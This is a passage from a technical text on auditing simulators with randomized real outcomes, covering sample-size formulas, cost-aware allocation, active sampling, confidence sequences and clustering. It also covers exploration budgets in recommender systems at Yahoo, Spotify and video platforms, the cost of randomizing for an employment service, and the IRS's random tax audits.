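| What is the simulator bias, to within ±0.03? | $(1.96 \times 0.40/0.03)^2$ | 683 |
| What is the success rate, to within ±0.03, without a simulator? | $(1.96 \times 0.50/0.03)^2$ | 1,068 |
| Is there a bias of 0.05? | $(2.80 \times 0.40/0.05)^2$ | about 502 |
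| What is the bias at each of ten offices, to within ±0.05? | $10 \times (1.96 \times 0.40/0.05)^2$ | about 2,460 |
| Which of two plans is better, if they succeed 52% and 48% of the time? | $2.80^2 \times 0.4992/0.04^2$ | about 2,450 per plan |
| The same, using good simulator scores | $2.80^2 \times 0.32/0.04^2$ | about 1,570 per plan |
| Is the disaster rate below 1%? | $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99$ | 299, if no disaster occurs |
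| Is the disaster rate below 0.1%? | $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999$ | 2,995, if no disaster occurs |

### Spreading executions across kinds of case

Neyman allocation takes more executions from groups with more variable residuals. When some plans cost more to carry out than others, the rule also has to allow for cost. If group *g* contains a share $W_g$ of all cases, has residuals with standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and costs $c_g$ per execution, the best number of executions for a fixed budget is proportional to

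$$\frac{W_g\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{c_g}}.$$

At that split, spending one more euro on any group reduces the variance of the estimated bias by the same amount, so moving money between groups cannot reduce the variance further.

Suppose 60% of the recommended plans are courses, which cost €200 each and have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.30. The other 40% are subsidised placements, which cost €3,200 each and have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.45. The service has €560,000 to spend and will weight the two groups by their real shares.

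| How the service splits the money | Courses | Placements | Standard error of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to cases | 240 | 160 | 0.0184 |
| By variation, ignoring cost | 165 | 165 | 0.0198 |
| By cost, ignoring variation | 764 | 127 | 0.0172 |
| By variation and cost | 560 | 140 | 0.0170 |

Allowing for variation alone makes the estimate worse than a proportional split, because it spends more on the expensive placements. A split that allows for cost alone achieves nearly all the possible gain, which is convenient for a first audit because the service knows what its plans cost but can only guess how much the residuals will vary.

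### Splitting money between scores and outcomes

Scores cost money too if the simulator is slow or expensive to run. More scores reduce the chance error in the average score, and more real outcomes reduce the error in the correction. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for dividing a budget between them. They treat the total variance as $a/N + b/n$, where $N$ is the number of scored cases, $n$ is the number with real outcomes, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much each part varies. If a score costs $c_f$ and an outcome costs $c_Y$, the best ratio is

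$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_Y}} \times \sqrt{\frac{b}{a}}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal and an outcome costs 100 times as much as a score, there should be one outcome for every ten scores, because of the square root.

In Landesberg and Narayan's chatbot experiment, a grade from the cheap judge cost 0.064 times as much as one from the oracle. The judge scored 1,000 answers, the oracle also graded 50 of them, and about 90% of the variance came from the correction. That makes $b/a$ about 0.45, so the best share of answers for the oracle to grade is √0.064 × √0.45, or 17%. They used 5%, which they say they chose to save money. For the same money, they could have had the judge score about 490 answers and the oracle grade 83 of them, which would have cut the variance by a quarter.

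The rule is also a way to check an existing budget. At the best split, the correction's share of the variance equals the share of the money spent on real outcomes. In the example with 50 oracle grades, the grades took 44% of the money but the correction caused 90% of the variance, so there were too few grades.

The employment service doesn't need this rule, because it scores every plan anyway to make its recommendations. It should spend its whole audit budget on executions. The rule matters more when each simulated result takes a long time to produce, as in *Memphis*, where one trial takes GPT-6.1 Sol 4 to 10 hours.

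### Active sampling

Zrnic and Candès's method, *active sampling*, gives uncertain predictions a higher chance of being checked. They tested it on data where they already had all the answers. To measure approval of two politicians' messages after the 2020 US election, it needed about 25% fewer survey responses than uniform sampling with the same predictions. The reduction was 20% to 25% in a study of proteins and over 60% in a census analysis of age and income.

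How much an audit can save depends on how unevenly the errors are spread, a condition that *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also identifies in its experiments with cheap and expensive raters. Write $e$ for the typical size of the residual in a given kind of case. With ideal probabilities, the number of executions shrinks to a fraction

$$\frac{(\text{mean of } e)^2}{\text{mean of } e^2}$$

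of what uniform sampling needs. If *e* is 0.40 for everyone, the fraction is 1 and there is nothing to gain. If *e* is 0.10 for half the clients and 0.50 for the rest, the fraction is 0.69, a saving of 31%. Savings of 60% require a few cases with very large errors, which are more likely with incomes than with yes-or-no outcomes.

Retraining can correct poor guesses about *e*. When Zrnic and Candès used a model trained on only ten survey responses, active sampling did worse than a uniform lottery. When they retrained the model and updated the probabilities after every 100 new responses, active sampling again did better than the lottery, saving 30% to 35%. The employment service could not update that often, because it waits six months for each outcome.

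Li and colleagues combine uniform and uneven sampling, choosing the mix that performs best under the worst plausible errors in the estimated residual sizes. They prove that in large samples the result is at least as precise as uniform sampling, provided the auditor can estimate the best mix accurately. Such an estimate is hard to get in a first audit.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* presents a later method that learns from data how steeply the probability of a check should rise with the model's uncertainty. It chooses the probabilities to make the final comparison between groups more precise, instead of each group's average. The paper's example compares the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40, using a model that reads chest X-rays. The estimate was about as precise as one made without the model from nearly three times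 as many randomly chosen labels, so part of the gain comes from the predictions themselves. An employment service could use this method to compare older and younger clients.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active sampling to averages over pairs or larger groups of cases. One such average is the share of pairs that a simulator puts in the right order, so the extension could help audit a simulator's rankings.

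A service could try active sampling in two waves. In spring it would use a proportional lottery. Once the outcomes arrive in autumn, it would estimate where the residuals are largest and set new probabilities for a second lottery. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that learning the probabilities from the data creates dependencies that complicate the analysis. For a simple average, the estimate stays unbiased if the service fixes each wave's probabilities before its draw, weights each residual by the probability that applied at the time, and decides beforehand how much each wave will count.

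### Looking at the results early

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the analyst computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Managers may prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. Each check is another chance for an accurate simulator to appear biased. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if managers keep checking indefinitely.

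A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The analyst can therefore look after every outcome and stop at any time. One standard version, which developed from the statistician Herbert Robbins's work around 1970, extends on each side of the mean by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{cn}\right)\ln\frac{1+cn}{0.05^2}} .$$

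The analyst fixes the positive constant *c* beforehand, which determines the sample size at which the sequence is most efficient. The formula is exact for normally distributed residuals with a known standard deviation and approximate for other residuals when the sample is large. For small audits of yes-or-no outcomes, the service would need a version designed for bounded data. Zrnic and Candès note that some of their results also have versions that hold at every sample size.

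These intervals are wider than those for a single look, but they let the service stop early when the simulator is badly wrong. With *c* = 0.005, the margin after 400 executions is ±0.065 instead of ±0.039. Reaching ±0.03 takes about 1,640 executions, 2.4 times the 683 needed for a single look. If the true bias is −0.10, the interval has at least an even chance of excluding zero by the 210th outcome.

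If the employment service plans only a few looks at the results, it can reduce the number of executions it needs by dividing the 5% error between them. With two looks and a 97.5% interval at each, it needs about 890 executions to reach ±0.03 at the second. Dividing the error equally requires fewer executions than the confidence sequence for up to about 20 looks, and designs from medical trials that demand stronger evidence at the early looks can require fewer still. Since each outcome takes six months, the service should plan two or three looks. Confidence sequences suit systems where outcomes arrive within minutes.

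### Clustered cases

The formulas assume that each execution adds independent information. If the lottery picks whole offices and audits several clients in each, those clients share a local job market and the same caseworkers, so their residuals tend to be similar. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of audits per office and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the residuals' variance that comes from differences between offices. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent audits they are worth.

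Even a small correlation increases the number of audits needed. With 20 audits in each of 20 offices and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 400 audits are only as informative as about 205 independent ones. Matching 683 independent audits would take about 1,332 audits in 67 offices, at 20 per office. Auditing more clients in the original 20 offices would never be enough, because at this ρ no number of audits there can be more informative than 400 independent ones. The service would need at least 35 offices, however many clients it audited in each.

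A lottery that picks individual clients from the whole country avoids this penalty when the question is about this year's clients. The penalty returns if the service wants to generalise to new offices or later years. For example, a factory closure may have made the simulator look too optimistic for everyone in one town, and another town's economy may differ.

The analysis has to account for clustering. One method subtracts the overall mean from each residual, adds up the results within each office, and estimates the variance from those office totals. Landesberg and Narayan resample whole prompts instead of individual answers, because different chatbots' answers to the same prompt are related. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, so neither works for an audit of three offices.

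### The cost of one rate in *Memphis*

*Memphis* illustrates how many real attempts it can take to check one number in a simulator. In the real attempt in Cairo, technicians missed three of five promised times. The 90% interval for the true rate of missed times runs from 27% to 85%, so the builders could not tell whether technicians are usually late or usually on time. The researchers estimate that narrowing the interval to ±10 percentage points would take about 65 promised times, or 13 real attempts like the first.

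The figure comes from the formula for an average, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because the interval is 90%. This gives $1.645^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.1^2$, or about 65. The same margin at the 95% confidence used for the employment service would require about 93 promised times, or 19 attempts.

Even 13 attempts may be too few, because the calculation treats all 65 promised times as independent. Those within one attempt can involve the same technicians, manager and traffic. If the correlation within an attempt were 0.2, the design effect for five promised times would be 1.8, and the estimate would rise to about 24 attempts.

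## Exploration budgets in recommender systems

Websites that recommend news, music and video have long made random choices to learn from the results, because each mistake does little harm. A dull article wastes a few seconds of a visitor's time, far less than the months a job-seeker loses on the wrong course. Even so, these platforms limit how much they randomize. An *exploration budget* is the limit an organisation sets on the traffic, cases or expected loss it will allow for actions chosen in order to learn from them.

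### Yahoo's random traffic

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one news story at a time from a pool of about 20 that editors refreshed every hour. Yahoo used the random string in each browser's cookie to select a group of visitors, and showed them stories drawn at random from the pool. Between 1 and 10 November, this group produced about 40 million records, which Li and colleagues used to test recommendation algorithms without running them on the live site.

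Their method, called *replay*, keeps only the visits where the new algorithm would have picked the story that Yahoo showed. It can also test an algorithm that learns as it goes, because the analyst goes through the log one visit at a time and lets the algorithm learn only from the matching visits. With 20 stories to choose from, replay keeps roughly two million of 40 million records.

Discarding so many visits does not bias the result. Yahoo chose stories uniformly at random, regardless of the visitor or what the new algorithm had learned, so every visit has the same chance of being kept. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of visits, picks and clicks is as likely in replay as in live use, as long as visits are independent and the mix of visitors and stories stays the same.

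For a fixed rule, the error of replay shrinks with the square root of the number of records. An algorithm that learns can be harder to evaluate. Li and colleagues imagine two stories, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody does, and an algorithm that permanently chooses one after seeing the first visitor. Its average click rate over many runs is 50%, but any single replay gives 0% or 100%, no matter how long the log is. The remedy is to repeat the replay several times and average the results.

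The researchers also checked replay against live traffic. Over the same ten days, another group of visitors saw the story with the highest estimated click rate. The replayed click rates came close to the live ones for individual stories and for each day. To get this match, they had to count consecutive views of the same story as one, because live visitors kept seeing the winning story and may have clicked less each time.

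For algorithms that learn, replay was better at comparing click rates than at predicting the rates themselves. Yahoo's live system followed business rules that the log did not record, such as forcing a story onto the page for a set period. The ratio of replayed to live click rates therefore changed from day to day, but on any given day it was similar across algorithms.

The employment service could use replay too, with far fewer cases. If it chose uniformly at random among all five plans for each of 1,000 people, a new advisor's recommendation would match the executed plan for about 200 of them. Those 200 outcomes would give the advisor's success rate to within about seven percentage points.

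### Ways to set the budget

Yahoo set its budget as a *share of traffic*, so some visitors got random stories on every visit and the rest got none. A platform can instead use a *reserved slot*, which puts one exploratory item on everyone's page. A *share of engagement* limits how much viewing or clicking the platform risks losing to exploratory items, and a *cap per item* limits how often it shows any one untested item.

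The table applies each budget to an invented platform with a million sessions a day and 20 items on a page.

| Budget | Exploratory displays a day | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic, with fully random pages | 200,000 | 10,000 sessions, 20 items each |
| One reserved slot on every page | 1,000,000 | Everyone, one item each |
| A five-item row that puts 1% of engagement at risk | 500,000 | The 10% of sessions that scroll down to it |
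| A cap of 200 displays for each of 2,000 new items | Up to 400,000 | Whoever the platform picks for each item |

Reserving a share of traffic for exploration is the simplest budget to run, and it provides data about every position on the page, but it gives a few people much worse service. A reserved slot makes the service only slightly worse for many people, though the results apply only to that position. Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, describe how YouTube filled one fixed position with exploratory videos that bypassed the main ranking system. They point out that the published account doesn't explain how YouTube picked the position.

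### A row of random titles

Chen and Hegde wanted a systematic way to choose the position. They worked with a streaming service that has more than 100 million monthly users and measured how many sessions reached each row of its homepage and how much engagement each row produced. They chose a position that about 10% of sessions reached and that accounted for about 1% of homepage engagement. The row they put there, called "Something Completely Different", drew titles at random from a list that had passed a basic quality check.

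If viewers ignored the row completely, the service would lose roughly that 1%. A row near the top would collect data faster but put far more viewing at risk.

The researchers compared the row with a second design, which inserted random titles into the personalised "Recommended for You" row. To put the same 1% of engagement at risk, they had to work out what share of positions to fill with random titles. If the personalised row produces 20% of all engagement, random titles in 5% of its positions put 5% × 20% = 1% at risk. They also chose the positions at random, which matters because the first few positions in a row probably attract most of the viewing.

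Compared with users who saw no random titles, engagement was 0.28% higher with the separate row (p = 0.062) and 0.13% lower with the insertions (p = 0.431). Neither difference is statistically significant. The p-values imply 95% intervals of about −0.01% to +0.57% for the row and −0.45% to +0.19% for the insertions. The test therefore doesn't show that a random row increases viewing, but a large loss from the row is unlikely. Chen and Hegde suggest that viewers accept random titles more readily in a separate row, and say a larger experiment could test this.

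Chen and Hegde then used the data to improve recommendations. For each pair of titles, they calculated how much past viewers of the first watched the second when it appeared in the random row. The service used these figures to suggest extra titles for the homepage, and engagement rose by 0.94% (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the new suggestions helped, but weaker evidence that randomization did, because the control group got no extra suggestions. A third group, with suggestions built the same way from ordinary viewing data, would have tested whether the randomized data made a difference.

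The row would be less useful for auditing a simulator of viewers. Its titles are drawn uniformly from the approved list, and only people who scroll far down the page see them. The mean residual would describe random titles shown to people who had found nothing they wanted higher up, which is very different from the service's own recommendation distribution.

### What an ordinary A/B test misses

Chen and Hegde needed a second experiment to find a benefit, which is common. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of a short-video platform with billions of users, reports that A/B tests of exploration often show no gain or even a loss. One reason is that both arms of the test usually train on the same data.

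Suppose a test shows exploratory videos to 5% of users, which lowers their engagement by 0.3%. Their reactions join the data that trains the recommender for everyone. If the extra data raises engagement by 0.5%, users in both arms benefit equally, and the test measures only the 0.3% loss. Compared with a platform that never explored, the exploring arm is 0.2% better off. In practice, the training benefit may not appear in either arm, because exploratory traffic is typically only 1% to 5% of the total, often too little to change what the model learns.

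Su and colleagues solved this with a *data-diverted* test. They logged the two arms separately and trained one model on each log. Then they ran both models in the same system, without exploration, so that any difference in user satisfaction came from the training data. The model trained on exploratory data did better, and its lead grew over three months. Since each model learned from only part of the platform's data, the gain at full scale could differ.

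The arms of an A/B test also share a catalogue. When exploration helps a new video become popular, the main recommender starts showing it to the control group. To prevent this, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would see only a randomly chosen 5% of the catalogue, and another 5% would see only a different 5%. The equal shares matter because 5% of users exploring the entire catalogue would spread their attention too thinly to change the catalogue. The researchers also often kept all of a creator's videos in the same arm.

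In the exploring arm, the platform reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. A video left exploration after a set number of positive interactions and had to compete on its own. Su and colleagues found that within seven days, the exploring arm had 119.4% more videos with over 100 positive interactions and 58.5% more with over 1,000. Over three months, it had between 48% and 54% more at each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million, so exploration was finding future hits as well as videos with a small audience.

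To test whether a bigger catalogue makes users happier, they then hid a fixed random share of videos from each user for four weeks, with a different set hidden for each person. The number of satisfied daily users fell. The loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. But hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as newcomers, so adding new videos may not simply have the opposite effect. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit of a bigger catalogue could level off once it is large enough.

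Shared training data is a problem when comparing two arms. It does not affect an audit in the same way, because each residual compares an action's outcome with the score saved for that action.

### Caps for individual items

A reserved slot limits the total number of exploratory displays but does not determine how to divide them among items. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Google that divides billions of displays among millions of new items. The system aims to maximise the number of *discoverable* items, those that the ordinary recommender later recommends at least a minimum number of times.

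Equal shares would waste much of the budget. Some items will succeed without help, others will fail whatever the platform does, and a few would succeed with slightly more traffic than an equal share provides. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict an item's chance of becoming discoverable at different levels of traffic. They also set a minimum and a maximum number of displays for each item.

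If an item is very likely to succeed with the maximum traffic, the system gives it only as much as it needs to reach a high target probability of success. An item with a moderate chance gets the maximum. Items with a poor chance get traffic in proportion to how well users respond to them, in case the model's estimates are too low.

For example, suppose a platform has a million displays for 10,000 new videos. It might give 50 each to 1,000 likely hits and the maximum of 300 each to 2,000 borderline videos. The other 7,000 would share the remaining 350,000, an average of 50 each. Equal shares would give every video 100, a third of what the borderline videos get here.

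The model had an *AUC* of 0.96, which means that 96% of the time it would give an item that became discoverable a higher chance than one that didn't. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare successes, was 0.84. Wang and colleagues say that the system shifted traffic towards less popular items and improved the platform's main measures, but they give no figures for the live gains.

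The high accuracy doesn't show that the system divides traffic well. A model can score 0.96 mostly by telling good videos from bad ones, but dividing traffic well depends on knowing how much another 100 displays would help a particular video. Production data are unreliable for estimating that effect, because the system has already given different amounts of traffic to videos with different prospects. Wang and colleagues keep retraining the model on such data, so its estimate of that effect could be wrong. Randomly varying the number of displays for a small share of videos would measure the effect directly.

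### Finding good items and measuring a simulator

A platform looking for hits should favour promising items, since showing hopeless ones wastes displays. But the residuals will then over-represent promising items, so their plain average can be misleading.

Suppose a simulator predicts how often viewers will finish each of 1,000 new videos. Its scores are 5 percentage points too low for the 200 most promising videos and 10 points too high for the other 800, so the simulator bias over all 1,000 is −0.07. The platform shows each promising video with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05, so it gets results for about 100 promising videos and 40 others. The plain mean residual is about +0.007, which makes the simulator look accurate. Weighting each residual by the inverse of its propensity gives the correct −0.07, but the platform can do this only if it recorded the propensities.

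Some exploration methods make it easier than others to record propensities, the probabilities with which the system picks each item. In *epsilon-greedy* exploration, the system picks a random item a fixed share of the time, commonly 5%, and the top-scoring item otherwise. With 20 items and a 5% share, the top item has a propensity of 0.9525 and each of the others has 0.0025.

*Upper confidence bound* methods add a bonus to the scores of items the model is uncertain about, then pick the item with the highest total. They explore without randomness, so every item except the one picked has a propensity of zero, and weighting can't correct for the items left out.

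*Thompson sampling* draws a plausible value for each item from the model's uncertainty and picks the item with the highest draw. Any item that could plausibly be best therefore has some chance of being picked, but that chance usually has no simple formula. Chen and Hegde note that this makes the amount of exploration hard to control or measure. An engineer can estimate an item's propensity by repeating the draw many times with the same version of the model. A thousand repeats would usually estimate a propensity of 0.05 to within about 0.014, but would be almost useless for one of 0.001.

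Platforms may still prefer Thompson sampling because it explores efficiently. Su and colleagues tested a version that uses a neural network's internal features to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. In a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each arm, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of different topics users responded to rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. Even an ordinary A/B test can therefore detect a benefit from exploration guided by uncertainty.

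A platform that wants both to find successful items and to run an audit can reserve part of its exploration budget for items chosen uniformly at random. If 10% of exploratory displays are chosen this way, every eligible item has a known minimum probability of being shown, and the other 90% can still favour promising items.

### Spotify's offline estimates

Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, tested how well estimates from logged random choices predict live results for 12 systems that recommend playlists to Spotify users. The outcome was whether someone who saw a playlist played at least 30 seconds of a track from it. In A/B tests in the summer of 2018, each system served about 1% of users, and the best achieved 1.56 times the baseline's rate.

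The offline estimates used 1.34 million records from Spotify's production system, which made some choices at random and recorded the probability of each choice. Each outcome's weight was the new system's probability of showing the playlist divided by the production system's. As at Stripe, a few records with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

The researchers tried two ways to limit this. A *cap* replaces any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. *Normalization*, described earlier, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records.

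They also had a small log from users whose pages Spotify had shuffled completely. The table compares the order of the 12 systems in four offline estimates with their order in the A/B tests. *Kendall's tau* is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average if one is random.

| Log and estimator | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Production log, cap of 100 | 0.333 | 44 of 66 |
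| Production log, cap of 1,000,000 | 0.424 | 47 of 66 |
| Production log, cap of 100,000, normalized | 0.636 | 54 of 66 |
| Shuffled log, no cap | 0.394 | 46 of 66 |

Only the normalized estimate ranked the systems significantly better than a random order would. It put the two best systems in the top two places, though it swapped them. It was much less accurate about the size of the improvement, putting the best system's rate at 2.59 times the baseline's instead of 1.56. An organisation could use such an estimate to decide which systems to test live, but not to forecast their results.

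The cap of 100 gave the most dangerous result. The estimates looked precise and most pairs of systems seemed significantly different, but the system ranked first was the fourth worst in the A/B tests.

The 0.636 is probably a little too high. Gruson and colleagues chose the best of several estimators by comparing them with the A/B results, so the optimizer's curse applies. A fairer test would choose the estimator first and then apply it to new systems.

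The shuffled log did poorly even though its propensities were the simplest, partly because it was small. It covered only 6,285 sessions, since Spotify did not want to give many people a random page. With about 200 playlists to choose from, a new system would rarely have chosen the same playlist as the random draw. At Yahoo, by contrast, about two million records matched.

Gruson and colleagues doubt that more shuffled data would have fixed the problem. Their estimates assume that a playlist's appeal doesn't depend on the other playlists on the page, which may be part of the explanation. A good playlist on a page of poor ones might attract more plays because it has less competition, or fewer because the user gives up. Randomizing one slot on an otherwise normal page avoids most of this difficulty.

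Shuffled data were more useful for training. Seven of the 12 systems used the same set of features. In the A/B tests, the four of these trained on shuffled data averaged 1.43 times the baseline's rate, and the three trained on reweighted production data averaged 1.42. In the offline analysis, shuffled data had only a 0.01% chance of being the best training source.

### Simulated users and past A/B tests

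Offline estimates need a log of users being shown the relevant items. A language model that simulates users can react to any item, so it is attractive for testing new recommenders. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, a simulator that generates a daily life for each user, including their location, mood, budget and reason for looking at recommendations, and then simulates their browsing. The researchers trained the underlying model to explain real users' past choices.

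ContextSim was tested against the results of 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. For each test, it created one simulated user for every real one, using only information from before the test. It then ran the competing recommendation strategies on these simulated users and estimated the average number of pages visited, the platform's main measure. Across the 55 tests, ContextSim's estimates had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of any other simulator in the comparison, and the differences were statistically significant.

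Using 55 tests is a strength, since a simulator could match one or two by luck. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so it could be perfect even if every simulated user visited twice as many pages as the real one.

A high correlation might not even show that the simulator gives the better strategy a higher score. Suppose each test compares two strategies, and results differ more between tests than within them, perhaps because some tests involved keener users. A simulator that ranks the tests correctly but scores the worse strategy higher in all 55 would have a rank correlation of 0.9995 over the 110 results. The share of tests in which the simulator scores the better strategy higher would be easier to interpret, as would the correlation between the simulated and real differences between the two strategies in each test.

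*UserArena*, the comparison of eight shopper simulators described earlier, did measure differences, but for only one A/B test. A study with many tests and a predicted effect for each would combine the two approaches and give stronger evidence than either.

Bougie and colleagues also used ContextSim to choose settings for a live recommender. The average share of items that users viewed was 0.589 with those settings, compared with 0.521 for the original system and 0.535 for settings chosen by a standard offline accuracy measure. Satisfaction scores rose from 3.82 to 4.24. These real outcomes are more persuasive than ratings of how human the simulated users seem, but they come from logs collected after each version went live. If the versions ran at different times or served different users, some of the improvement could have other causes.

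Randomized displays allow a more detailed check, because a researcher can show a simulated user the same item that the real user saw and compare the two reactions. Some platforms have published data that could be used for this. Chen and Hegde mention one such dataset, KuaiRand, which includes randomly displayed videos.

Drawing uniformly from a large catalogue is an inefficient way to audit a recommender's own choices. If a platform draws from 10,000 titles, the draw will match the recommender's top choice about once in 10,000 displays, so a million random displays would yield only about 100 residuals for top choices. Drawing uniformly from the recommender's ten highest-ranked titles would yield about 100,000.

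## What randomizing costs when mistakes are expensive

Unlike a video platform, the employment service can do serious harm by choosing at random, so it needs to estimate how much harm its lottery will do before it decides how many cases to include.

### Counting the cost

Some of the cost is administrative. Once the service follows the advisor in every case, everyone gets a plan anyway, so the audit adds little cost beyond the follow-up. If confirming an outcome takes a €20 phone call, following up 1,000 people costs €20,000.

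The larger cost is usually the jobs that people miss because they got a worse plan. Call a case a *departure* if the lottery replaces the advisor's first choice with another plan. The *shortfall* is how much lower the person's real chance of a job is with the replacement. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{number of departures} \times \text{mean shortfall}.$$

A coin flip between the top two plans in 1,000 cases gives 500 people the runner-up. If their chance of being in work falls short of what the top plan offers by 0.04 on average, the expected result is 20 fewer people in work. A uniform draw over all five plans gives 800 people a plan other than the top one, and with a mean shortfall of 0.15, the expected result is 120 fewer people in work. The table adds two designs in between, with assumed shortfalls of 0.04, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.26 for the plans ranked second to fifth.

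| Draw in 1,000 cases | Departures | Mean shortfall | Fewer people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between the top two | 500 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Draw weighted towards high scores | 450 | 0.087 | 39 |
| Uniform draw over the top three | 667 | 0.075 | 50 |
| Uniform draw over all five | 800 | 0.15 | 120 |

The weighted draw departs less often than the coin flip but loses nearly twice as many jobs, because it sometimes picks plans ranked far down the list. If the service values a job at €10,000, even the coin flip loses €200,000 worth of jobs, ten times what the phone calls cost.

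Randomizing can also improve outcomes. In the trial phase, the advisor's plans beat usual practice by seven percentage points, so about 28 more of the 400 people were in work because of the lottery.

An average can hide a rare, severe harm. If the runner-up plan causes one person in 500 to lose their benefits, there is a 63% chance of at least one such loss among 500 departures. The service should set a separate limit on such harms instead of converting them into fractions of a job. Past experience may give only a loose upper bound on the risk. Even if 300 earlier clients all kept their benefits, the true rate could still be high enough to average almost five losses among the next 500.

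### Estimating the shortfall without trusting the simulator

The 0.04 is the difference between the simulator's scores for the top plan (0.62) and the runner-up (0.58). The service is therefore relying on the scores it wants to check when it decides whether the loss from randomizing is acceptable.

The scores may overstate or understate the loss from randomizing. In the earlier example where all five plans were equally good, the top two scores differed by 0.067 on average, only because of the simulator's errors. A service that believed those scores would expect a coin flip between the top two plans to lose 33 jobs, when it would lose none. But if the simulator scores runner-up plans 0.10 too high and top plans correctly, the real shortfall is 0.14, and the coin flip loses 70 jobs instead of the 20 implied by the scores.

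We can put a crude upper bound on the loss without using the simulator. At worst, a plan finds nobody a job, so the mean shortfall can't exceed the top plans' success rate. If ordinary follow-up shows that 52% of people with top plans find work, 500 departures from those plans would mean at most 260 fewer people finding work, on average. Past records of the runner-up plans would suggest a much smaller figure, though it could be too low if caseworkers gave those plans to their keenest clients.

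A small first wave gives a better bound. Suppose a lottery gives 100 people the runner-up plan and 46 of them find work, compared with 52% of those who get the top plan. The estimated shortfall is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the service can be 95% confident that the shortfall is below about 0.14. The remaining 400 departures would then lose at most 57 jobs on average. The service has to wait six months for this figure, but it exposes only 100 people to the risk of a worse plan to get it.

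### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long accepted the drawbacks of choosing cases at random. Its National Research Program, a large real example of random execution, examines tax returns chosen by a stratified lottery. Each return is a case, and examining it reveals how much tax the person failed to report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports between 12,756 and 14,656 of these examinations for each year from 2006 to 2011, of which between 53.7% and 55.7% a year ended with no change to the tax owed.

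Examiners check these returns almost line by line, while an ordinary audit looks at particular issues. The agency uses the results to train a risk model called the Discriminant Function, which helps it choose returns for ordinary audits. It also uses them to estimate how much individuals' misreported income adds to the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It doesn't use ordinary audits for either purpose, and those audits mostly cover returns that already looked suspicious.

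The people audited bear much of the burden. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024) lists advisers' fees, time spent gathering documents, and stress. In 1995, a U.S. House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for these expenses. For 14,000 people a year, that would cost at most $42 million. Congress did not adopt the credit, and the IRS instead stopped the random audits under pressure.

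When the IRS stopped its random audits, it could no longer update the formulas it uses to select returns for audit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service says this probably subjected more honest taxpayers to pointless audits and reduced audit revenue, though it gives no figures. The IRS later revived the random audits under their present name.

### Collecting revenue and measuring at the same time

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and measure it. They used the research program's records for 2006 to 2014, in which the result of every examination was known. For each year, a selection method chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and could use only their results. It chose at random in the first two years. After that, it used a model trained only on results at least two years old, which imitated the delay in real audits. The researchers repeated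 the test on 20 random subsets of the records.

Their own method is *Adaptive Bin Sampling*. A model predicts the unreported tax for each return, and the method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then picks a bin, favouring those with high predictions, and draws a return from it at random. Every return has a known, positive probability of being selected, so an analyst can weight the results to estimate average misreporting across the pool. A minimum probability for each bin keeps the weights from growing too large.

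The table compares this method with simpler ones. Bias is the average error in the estimate of misreporting, as a percentage of the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation of that error.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
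| 10% at random, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% at random, estimate from those alone | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The adaptive bins found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random selection, with fewer audits of honest people. They found slightly less than choosing the highest predictions, but the two intervals overlap.

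The adaptive bins give a noisier estimate of misreporting than random selection does. In Henderson and colleagues' results, the variance is about 2.8 times as large, so the adaptive bins would need about 2.8 times as many audits to be as precise as a random sample. The paper gives the variance ratio as 1.7, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

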